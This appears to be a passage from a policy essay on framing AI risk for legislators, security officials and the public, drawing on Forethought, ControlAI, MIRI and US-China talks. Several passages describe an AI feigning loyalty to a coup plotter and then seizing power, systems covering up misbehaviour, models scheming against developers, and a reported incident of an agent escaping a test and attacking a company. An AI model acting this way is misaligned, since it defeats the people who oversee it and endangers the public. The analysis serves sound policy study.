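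This may largely explain the view that lasting authoritarian rule is the likelier disaster. An opinion article in Asia Times calls the concentration of AI power "arguably a greater threat to humanity" than AI escaping its guardrails. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Such a regime could last only if its AI kept obeying it, so evidence that control will fail is also evidence against permanent human tyranny. A speaker who says that control is impossible can't compare the two dangers by how likely they are, because he leaves no chance that control will hold.

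People also disagree about whether a human takeover or an AI takeover would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Davidson adds that people who seize power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic. A commenter on the forum version recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. Someone who agrees with the commenter might ignore coups, or even hope that a dictator would at least end the race.

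That hope looks weak if the plotter would gain control but soon lose it. Forethought notes that a coup might succeed with AI that only pretended to be loyal and later seized power for itself. Davidson calls this an "unholy alliance", in which the AI plays along while an ambitious human gets it into the military. Borrowing a comparison from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, he likens the AI to the conquistadors, who helped local groups gain power over one another and then took it for themselves. The plotter would also have few people to check the AI for him, since most would oppose the coup.

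If builders can't control advanced AI, neither can someone who builds it to seize power, so the warning about loss of control applies to him too. 80,000 Hours likewise suggests that people who worry about misaligned AI may be less willing to attempt a power grab, because the AI might turn on them. This won't deter someone who is sure his engineers can keep the AI under control.

### What silence protects and what it costs

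People who avoid the subject usually fear that discussing it will make the prize look bigger and encourage a race. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but calls efforts to prevent it "a bit of a minefield". Publicity might give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone seeks power because they expect others to. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

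But listeners also hear from other people. In June 2026, Feith told the Senate banking committee how export controls could preserve America's technological, economic and national-security advantages, in a statement whose full title ends with "American Dominance" (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith 2026). Senators who heard this testimony already know there may be a prize, so another witness protects little by not mentioning it.

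Silence could also weaken the best defence against a coup. Davidson is optimistic mainly because he expects people to recognize the danger and unite against it while power is still widely spread. They are less likely to do that if those who know about the danger keep quiet. They may also have little time, since someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems before most people were alert to the possibility. One speaker who leaves coups out does little harm while Forethought and others publish freely about them, but the public would be badly unprepared if everyone who warned about AI left them out.

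A short speech can leave things out without being dishonest, but it misleads listeners if they need the missing fact to judge what the speaker is asking for. Suppose a speaker warns about loss of control and then asks for a single national project to build AI safely. Forethought accepts that such a project could ease the race and make models harder to steal. But it would also make a coup more likely, because no other developer would have AI good enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties. Listeners should know this before they agree to the project. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of AI seriously but thinks that safety is already becoming a reason to let a handful of companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems. A speaker who asks for limits on every developer, with outside inspection, has much less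 to disclose.

Omissions can also damage trust. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* credits Jack Clark of Anthropic with many helpful statements at a House hearing in June 2025, but complains that he "constantly pulled back from the brink" and passed up chances to tell people important things. Clark's reticence wasn't specifically about coups, and Mowshowitz follows AI more closely than most members of Congress. But members and their staff can read what specialists write about a hearing, so they may learn what a witness avoided saying.

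### Naming the person who might seize power

A speaker who includes the danger has to say who might seize power, and the answer affects how listeners respond. If it is a foreign government, the obvious response is to build powerful AI first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns of both AI that develops its own goals and AI-enabled global totalitarianism, and calls for strict export controls on hardware. Gizmodo reported "autonomy risks" and "misuse for seizing power" as items on the same list. Quartz took the essay's uncomfortable thesis to be that the AI prize is so glittering that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Readers of that summary learn that there is a prize as well as enormous risks.

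If the danger comes from someone in the listeners' own country, racing is a poor response, because it strengthens the companies and officials they have reason to fear. A senator who worries that a chief executive could command the army's robots won't want to give that executive more data centres, but may decide that people from the senator's own party should be in charge instead. 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight could stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. The speaker should therefore ask for limits that bind whoever holds office, and needn't explain in detail how a coup would work. 80,000 Hours also finds "power concentration" less provocative than "power grabs", but the milder phrase is vaguer, and some listeners will take it to mean companies with a large share of the market.

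### Five minutes before the Senate

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the text of a five-minute talk to a Senate subcommittee by the head of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, and guessed there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and misaligned systems might cover up their misbehaviour. He asked for far more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. He didn't mention anyone using obedient AI to seize power.

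A witness in his position could handle that danger in three ways:

| Policy | What the witness adds | What a senator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omit it | Nothing | The companies will lose control, so the government should slow them down |
| Give it equal weight | "We may lose control of these systems, or a dictator may use them to rule forever." | Somebody may win, and it had better be us |
| Include it only with safeguards | A request for audits and for limits on who can command military AI | These systems need checking, whoever owns them |

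Leaving these people out works fairly well here, because neither of Kokotajlo's requests would concentrate power. Transparency would even help prevent a coup, and Forethought also wants companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use their computing power. The only argument the senators don't hear is the one for rules on AI in the army and the civil service. If they ask about coups, Kokotajlo can point to his group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which includes spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

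Giving the two dangers equal weight is the worst choice for a talk this short, because they seem to contradict each other and the witness wouldn't have time to reconcile them. Beall (2025), in testimony to a House committee on competition with China, came close to this problem. Beall distinguished a commercial race, which he wanted America to win, from a race to superintelligence that "cannot be won – only survived". But he also said that superintelligence could destroy electrical grids "in the wrong hands or without guardrails", and that America must "dominate" in building and deploying AI. By "the wrong hands" he mainly meant hostile nations, which implies that some others would be the right hands. A member of Congress could quote him to support either a treaty or a faster American programme.

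A warning about AI-enabled coups suits a legislature particularly well when it comes with safeguards. Forethought expects the most likely plotters to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Legislators would be among the first to lose power, so the warning describes a threat to them more than an opportunity. The safeguards also give them something to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has little patience for alarm on its own, according to the headline of Stan (2026), *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that former AI insiders warned the New York City Council about loss of control in October, so a later witness may not need to spend all his time on it.

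Forethought's list of safeguards is too long for five minutes. It includes buying military AI from several suppliers, protecting whistleblowers, and keeping representatives of all major parties informed. In Qureshi's interview with Hadshar, Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. This would stop the executive from having it alone, but a witness who led with it would be offering legislators a share of the prize. He could say this instead:

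> Independent auditors should check these systems for hidden aims, whether they arose by accident or someone put them there. No official or company head should be able to command enough military AI to overthrow the government, even for the short time the AI might obey.

The audit comes first because it guards against both dangers, and a reporter may keep only one sentence. Points are often lost this way. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the five points of the AI Futures Project's plan that people will mostly discuss, and spreading power isn't among them. If the reporter kept only the line about military AI, the witness would seem to be saying that generals could control it. The words "for the short time" help prevent that, but he should use them only if he expects control to be brief.

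A witness can still leave coups out if he has time for only one request, or if he thinks AI won't obey anyone long enough to stage one. But a senator may ask whether a president could use such a system to stay in power. If the witness thinks so, he should say yes, and then explain why the president might lose control of it.

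## Speaking to governments and security officials

Most legislators can act on AI only through laws and budgets, which take time and attract publicity. A president, a defence minister or an intelligence chief can order somebody to build it, so more harm follows if they hear that AI is powerful but miss that it is dangerous. Karnofsky worried about these people most. He had the impression that people in national security take little interest in dangers to the whole world. That fits their job, which is to protect one country from others and so requires them to ask who will get a powerful new technology first.

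### How a threat becomes a shopping list

A 2023 post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, predicts that intelligence agencies will hear points about what AI can do "ten times louder" than points about its danger. Suppose a campaigner argues that governments should control who can buy advanced chips because criminals could otherwise use AI to hack everything. An intelligence agency has obvious uses for such an AI, and will want it before criminals get it. In a real case the post describes, a campaign group's website claimed that bad actors would probably use AI to hack almost everything and shut down the internet. The group changed the page after the post's author told them that the story was wrong about cybersecurity and might encourage people to invest in AI for cyberattacks.

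In a reply to a reader, the author compared governments' view of AI to a gun that can kill people but also spills out money. Officials want to own the gun and keep it from criminals. They won't consider that it might turn on everyone, including its owner, unless somebody explains how. The author therefore wanted campaigners to talk openly about extinction instead of hiding it behind more respectable worries, such as bioweapons.

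The figure of ten is a guess, and the author has since revised some of these views. After talking to people who work on policy, the author thought it might be fine to get a meeting by raising other dangers and then discuss extinction. People in Washington also told the author that some of the feared mistakes had happened, with the expected results. The author doesn't identify the mistakes, so outsiders can't check them, just as they can't check the instances Karnofsky had in mind.

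### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Securitization is political scientists' theory of how an issue comes to justify extreme measures. Somebody with authority declares that a threat endangers a group's survival. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures that normal politics would rule out, such as war or detention without trial. Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, explained the theory in *Against Aschenbrenner*, written under the username Deogin (2024). His example shows that the number of deaths alone doesn't settle what people treat as a matter of security. He imagines a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it, but if a missile killed five people there, bombing the launch site would become a serious option.

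It also matters whose survival is at stake. National securitization presents an issue as a threat to one nation that justifies extraordinary measures in its defence. Humanity macrosecuritization presents it as a threat to all of humanity that calls for joint restraint. For AI, they differ as follows:

| | National securitization | Humanity macrosecuritization |
|---|---|---|
| What has to survive | The nation | Humanity |
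| Where the danger comes from | A rival that gets superintelligence first | Superintelligence itself |
| What governments do | Build up military strength and try to stay ahead | Accept shared limits, even on their own projects |

Futerman took his main argument from a 2023 doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears examined ten attempts to deal with possible threats to humanity. They concerned international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, a ban on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. He found that attempts failed when the great powers didn't agree to put humanity's safety before their other concerns, and that they didn't agree because a national framing of the threat prevailed.

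Futerman relies most on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. Some physicists who had worked on the bomb warned that it endangered everyone, and governments took the idea seriously enough to negotiate over the Baruch Plan. But the great powers came to see losing an arms race as the greater danger, and officials who shared this view outmanoeuvred the scientists. Sears counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as partial or full successes.

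Futerman thinks *Situational Awareness* pushes AI towards the same failure. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". The word "existential" appears seven times, three times about a race with China and only once clearly about the danger of AI to humanity. Futerman thinks that once a government believes its survival depends on being ahead, it will race even without a real competitor. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the Nazi bomb project had failed, and it later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. That tendency is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country can take the lead quickly and then slow down to make AI safe.

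Officials can also deal with AI without treating it as a matter of survival. Most of what AI safety researchers had achieved by 2024, including technical standards and tests of new models, came through ordinary politics and expert advice. Futerman thinks a national framing would threaten this work too, because safety tests would look like a distraction from winning.

### Whether the framing decides the outcome

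Sears's cases have another possible explanation. Perhaps national framings prevail when a technology offers a military advantage, and governments would have behaved much the same whatever anyone called the danger. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a very large advantage. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but those chemicals gave nobody a military advantage and industry could replace them. Biological weapons are a better test because some states wanted them. Governments banned them by treaty in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

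Even the Baruch Plan had a problem that better wording might not have solved. Futerman acknowledges that the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union wouldn't promise not to build one until the Americans gave up theirs. He finds some hope in the comparison, because nobody has superintelligence yet, so nobody would have to give it up.

Readers of *Against Aschenbrenner* raised similar doubts. Stephen Clare objected that Futerman treats a choice between incentives as a choice between stories. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it as unstable, arguing that governments worried enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it. Futerman admitted he had missed this passage, but replied that states that mainly want safety might keep to a treaty, and that confidently predicting a treaty will fail could help make it fail. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner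 was too dismissive of cooperation, but he wanted Futerman to show that a national framing is more dangerous overall than an attempt at cooperation that might collapse. Charlie Harrison doubted that words are decisive, because military and economic incentives could matter as much or more.

Another reader noticed that part of the argument is circular. Sears counts a case as a failure only if states don't respond well enough to the danger, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. This doesn't prove the national framing caused the failure. Futerman agreed that he had put the point badly.

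Sears's thesis is therefore better evidence that national framings and failure occur together than that one causes the other. Framing probably matters most when the incentives to race and to hold back are nearly equal. In the race models described earlier, each country would hold back within a certain range of conditions if it trusted the other to do so. An official who sees the other country as the threat is unlikely to trust it. Outside that range, better wording would change little unless it also changed what officials believed about the danger or the prize.

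### Governments that understand half of it

In 2025 Futerman published another argument, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to speak to officials at all. He ranks governments by how "awake" they are to artificial general intelligence. A fully awake government believes that superintelligence is possible, gives it high priority, understands the advantage it might bring and knows that the AI itself could be fatal. He concedes that this combines several things into one scale.

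A government that is barely aware of what superintelligence could do may still slow AI down. Voters who fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy may demand rules that also hold back the most advanced projects, even if few politicians think about extinction. A government that fully understands the danger might negotiate a treaty. The worst position, which Futerman calls the "valley of doom", is in between, where officials understand how much power superintelligence could bring but think the threat is China. They may then override worries about both jobs and extinction because they put national survival first.

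*The Manhattan Trap* argues that any superintelligence, including a government's own, would endanger national security. Officials in the valley might still listen to this argument, but Futerman, who helped write the paper, considers it fragile. A government might believe that its data centres are safe under a mountain, or suspect its rival of having hidden ones. The argument also usually depends on officials believing in a decisive strategic advantage, the idea that the uncontrollability message is meant to avoid promoting. If a speaker warns about terrorists instead, officials may decide that only good people with AI can stop bad people with it.

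Whether a campaigner should wake a government depends on how safe things were beforehand and how likely he is to get officials across the valley. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60% if the government is unaware, 30% if it is half aware and 90% if it is fully aware. If p is the chance that a campaign produces full awareness instead of half, it should go ahead when:

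p > (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 50%

The calculation changes for a government that is already half aware, because silence would leave the chance at 30%. Even a small chance of full understanding then makes speaking worthwhile. In 2025 Futerman thought that Washington saw itself in a general technology race and not yet in a struggle for survival. Now that the president has ordered his agencies to speak of "Super Intelligence", officials have at least heard of its power. The case for keeping quiet is stronger in a country whose government has barely considered the subject.

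A campaigner who gets half an hour with an official should spend it on the danger AI poses to whoever builds it, because the official will hear from companies and generals about what AI can do. Futerman also advises separating the ordinary competition to sell and use AI from the race to superintelligence, as Beall tried to do in Congress. An official can then want his country's AI companies to prosper without wanting them to build something nobody can control.

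Officials may also reject the danger outright. Futerman notes that the American security establishment consistently treated nuclear winter as implausible, a convenient view for a country that relied on nuclear weapons.

### Briefing lawmakers in Britain

The most detailed account of warning lawmakers about loss of control is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez (2025), an adviser at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. It describes briefings with members of both houses of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI and used it mainly for small tasks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. In Futerman's terms, most of these people were still asleep rather than in the valley.

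García Martínez begins with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seeing who signed it makes the lawmaker want to know why these people are worried, whereas a stranger who simply announces that AI could kill everyone has to prove it at once. When loss of control comes up, García Martínez cites official sources, such as a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic".

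García Martínez next explains MIRI's point that AI is "grown, not built". Many lawmakers assumed that an AI could misbehave only if an engineer had programmed it to, and loss of control makes little sense to them until someone corrects that assumption. She then describes experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers. Some lawmakers also need to hear that a system can scheme without being conscious or evil, or that a company's board may not stop a dangerous project. In replies to readers, posting as leticiagarcia (2025), García Martínez agreed that stressing loss of control is important because this risk sets AI apart from other dangerous technologies. The risk is also why governments need to regulate how companies develop AI as well as how people use it.

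After each briefing, ControlAI asked the lawmaker to support a public statement, and by May 2025 one in three had done so. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 introductory briefings and more than 100 supporters by February 2026. The number of supporters reached 125 in early May, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About 48.5% of the people who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-author disclose that some of ControlAI's staff founded their group, which works with ControlAI.

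The statement's wording limits what we can infer from these signatures. It repeats the warning about extinction, praises specialized AI for helping growth and public services, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It does not say that nobody would control a superintelligence, or that racing is pointless, so a lawmaker could sign it and still want Britain or an ally to build one first. China came up in meetings, and García Martínez answered that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. Neither account records how many lawmakers found that answer convincing.

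The campaign provides some evidence that speakers needn't avoid the word "extinction" with politicians, at least when they can point to famous scientists who use it. Staff and MPs who saw the draft predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word, but more than 100 people did. ControlAI didn't test a milder statement, which might have attracted more support.

Things besides the message also helped. García Martínez mentions the spread of deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Support also grew faster after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because they introduced colleagues and made it safer for others to sign. That may explain much of the rise from one in three to nearly one in two. lgonza compares ControlAI's total after sixteen months with the 246 parliamentarians that Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gathered in about five and a half years. The comparison shows that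 ControlAI recruited quickly, but this could be due as much to its persistence in asking for meetings as to what it said in them.

Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026) reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further than signing and introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. He told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep such a system under human control, and called it a rogue power inside Britain's own data centres, "under no one's command". His message was almost entirely about uncontrollability, but he also spoke of national security and said that a truly sovereign country could not allow such a threat. This complicates Futerman's division, because Sobel presents the nation as what needs protecting and the AI as the enemy. A speaker could use the same combination with security officials,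 who could keep thinking about their own country. But since ControlAI wrote the bill, the speech is weak evidence of what an ordinary lawmaker remembers from a briefing.

Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, also shows how easily the two framings mix. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she said that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She worried that Britain was being left behind and relied entirely on American and Chinese models. Her position is consistent if the investment goes to ordinary AI, which ControlAI's statement praises. But a minister who read the interview quickly might remember only that AI is dangerous and that Britain needs more of it.

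Most of the people ControlAI briefed also aren't the listeners Karnofsky worried about. Backbenchers can't order an AI project, and Britain is behind the leaders, so backbenchers give up little by opposing superintelligence. Ministers mostly hear from others. lgonza counted at least 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI, though ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office. At least one security chief has used similar language. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and in those remarks he didn't mention who might gain by owning such a system.

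Evidence from a country that could win the race would be more valuable. In about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza considers this work too recent to compare with other campaigns. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits the group's briefings in Canada with a series of parliamentary hearings, at which Tegmark and Aguirre also testified. This shows that the message can get onto a legislature's agenda, but not how a defence ministry would respond.

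### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

Governments also send each other messages about AI. The first official AI dialogue between the United States and China, in May 2024, produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (2026). The two countries took the subject up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and discussed how to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the best models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Bessent said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate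 to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

Before that dialogue met in September, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged American officials to put loss of control on the agenda. The think tank wanted the two governments to:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow AI development
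- start a working group on how to slow it
- declare that research on controlling AI should be public
- issue a joint statement from Trump and Xi Jinping on loss of control

The think tank chose its words carefully. Bessent had just ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", so the think tank spoke of "pacing", a term that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had used in an open letter. It also took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post in which China Central Television, the state broadcaster, had asked the United States to separate such threats from mere technological competition. A Chinese official could accept that phrase without appearing to give in to an American demand.

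The argument can work even if neither government trusts the other or cares about humanity. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that nobody controlled could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. Framed this way, the uncontrollability message gives the Party a reason to worry about any superintelligence, including a Chinese one.

The think tank suspects, however, that Beijing trusts its own laboratories and fears a reckless American company. That could undermine the think tank's plan to begin with a technical briefing on the July incident, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is vivid and real, but Chinese officials might conclude from it that Americans are careless and that China should build superintelligence first, which is the reasoning behind Tan's "saviour premium". An American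 who gives the briefing should explain why a Chinese laboratory could make the same mistake.

The proposal to publish research on control has a similar weakness. The Center for American Progress argues that better methods of control give no country a lasting advantage, because a rival without them could still release an AI that harms everyone. Someone who hopes to win the race would disagree, because if only one country knew how to control a superintelligence, it would have what it was racing for. The proposal is easier to defend if nobody is close to a complete solution, since sharing partial methods then makes accidents less likely without giving anyone control of a superintelligence.

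By mid-September, American officials had broadened their language a little. Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) reported that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks", while Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical talks, not political ones. When the delegations met in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*), while the Chinese side described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

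Trump and Xi met in Washington five days later and reached no binding agreement on AI. They agreed only to continue the dialogue and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

Xi had said much the same in an earlier speech, when he asked governments to make sure that AI is "always under human control". This is the closest either leader came to the uncontrollability message, but Xi presented control as something to maintain and didn't say that a superintelligence would escape it. He also didn't say which humans he meant, and as the head of a ruling party he may well have meant the authorities. The researcher Zilan Qian has pointed out that Chinese writers also use "loss of control"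 in several senses. China still aims to lead the world in AI, so Xi's remarks don't show that he has stopped seeing it as a prize.

The American proposal shifted its focus from keeping models away from outsiders to incidents, which may have no human culprit. The shift may not be due to the people who had warned about loss of control, even though an alert system resembles the think tank's red phone. The July break-ins had alarmed both governments, and an approaching summit gave officials a reason to find something modest to agree on. Reuters had also reported before the talks that Washington wanted the two countries' laboratories to share information about AI cyberattacks. Neither side has to accept a theory of superintelligence to use an alert system. If a Chinese model broke out of a test and attacked an American company, Beijing could say so before Washington mistook the attack for an act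 of war.

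## Speaking to the public: the change of course in 2024 and 2025

Politicians need votes, so anyone trying to influence a government has a reason to talk to voters too. For a long time, the organizations most worried about superintelligence rarely addressed the public. They mostly did research, spoke to potential researchers, or dealt privately with companies and officials. By 2025 several were working hard to reach the general public. The change was sharpest at MIRI, which had spent about twenty years mainly on technical problems.

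### Why MIRI gave up on research alone

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and at first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Like the friend in Karnofsky's story, he saw the power of AI before he saw the danger, though he wasn't racing anyone to build it. He then decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

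In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, presented a new plan in January 2024 in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and the communications work would support the policy work.

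Bourgon's first reason was that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, which suggested there was less time left than they had thought.

His second reason was that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the most viewed page on Time's website for a week. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, adds that it prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio spoke out the same year. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum that December, Chuck Schumer, then the majority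 leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like those in the new plan seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the change in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research beyond the short term. In her view, the debate most lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories. She expected influencing those people to achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public. A reader objected to MIRI's pessimism because, by the reader's count, only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader therefore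 considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

### Blunt by design

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, set out its communications strategy in May 2024. The aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Until they were willing to do so, she asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", the controls and procedures that would let them stop later.

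Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Talking only to them would be expensive and probably not enough, since some policymakers can't judge MIRI's claims for themselves. She also wanted to reach their advisers, "particularly those with experience in national security", the group Karnofsky was most afraid of exciting. She included the general public because elected politicians want to please their constituents, and very technical readers partly because they would hold MIRI to a high standard.

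Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility rather than risk it on strange claims. She refused for three reasons. Many other organizations already worked that way, and she said many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but published watered-down versions of their views. She also thought audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when somebody is manipulating them. Most importantly, the request was so large that she believed "nothing but the full unvarnished message" would bring about the action required.

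This last reason depends on the fact that legislators usually compromise. Duleba feared that small concessions would weaken any law against dangerous AI until it no longer worked. She expected legislators to refuse such concessions only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including their own children. She accepted that some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it.

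Duleba divided MIRI's planned output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books and websites, should stay useful for years, while wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, follows the news. She imagined that someone would first hear of the danger on a talk show, look up MIRI's website or a book, and then follow MIRI on social media and see regular reminders. MIRI decided to start with the rock content because people who heard of the danger on a talk show would otherwise find nothing solid when they looked for more.

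She also listed what MIRI would leave to others. It would not organize protests, although some of its staff attended them, or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he was already short of time and energy and MIRI wanted a spokesperson other than him.

Another reason to want a different speaker was Yudkowsky's record of predicting how AI would develop, which a reader of MIRI's strategy called poor. According to this reader, he had expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself, had mocked the neural networks that later succeeded, and had played down the importance of computing power. These complaints don't refute the argument about control, but a short, blunt message gives the audience little to check, so they have to rely more on the speaker's judgement.

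### Slow progress in 2024

MIRI began 2024 with two people working on communications and hired three more by late April. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe describes how hard the team found it to publish anything. By spring, Duleba had concluded that a major obstacle was disagreement within MIRI about its audiences. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach would work.

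They settled some of these questions by talking, including at a retreat in August, but thought others needed experiments. Joe Rogero, one of the new writers, tried services for testing messages quickly. Duleba held long conversations with people who knew different amounts about AI, to see how they responded to each part of the argument. By the end of the year, MIRI had some new hypotheses about what to say, which still needed testing.

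The new website missed its planned launch in 2024 after many false starts on the text. The writers were trying to combine a friendly tone with MIRI's precision, for readers who knew less about the subject than MIRI's usual audience. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. They decided that in 2025 they would rather err in the other direction and speak in time, even when they weren't fully happy with the wording.

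In a comment on MIRI's end-of-year update on the EA Forum, one reader complained that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why anyone should donate. A member of the communications team agreed that the update was light on detail and replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up".

### The book and what followed

One of the projects MIRI couldn't yet discuss was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appeared on 16 September 2025. In a newsletter before the launch, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". The book was short, and an extensive online supplement covered the questions Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for.

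*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, but MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Yudkowsky and Soares had said beforehand that they probably wouldn't "ever see a dime". They wrote it to raise an alarm and judged it by whether people responded.

The book attracted unusually varied support. MIRI's newsletter of December 2025 lists praise from the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the musician Grimes, the economist Ben Bernanke and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. According to MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025), Soares appeared on Bannon's podcast and The Atlantic published an excerpt. A retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council also endorsed the book, so some people who had worked in national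 security understood a message about extinction and chose to pass it on. However, MIRI chose which endorsements to publish, and an official who drew the opposite lesson wouldn't have written one.

Journalists were more divided, with some calling the book essential reading and others dismissing it. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal quoted Clara Collier's critical review in Asterisk magazine, though Collier did grant that the book was more up to date and accessible. The title put some people off. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, had been reading AI enthusiasts and critics all year but hadn't planned to read this book, and called its title hyperbolic. Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to prevent that reaction by writing that they were "not exaggerating for effect".

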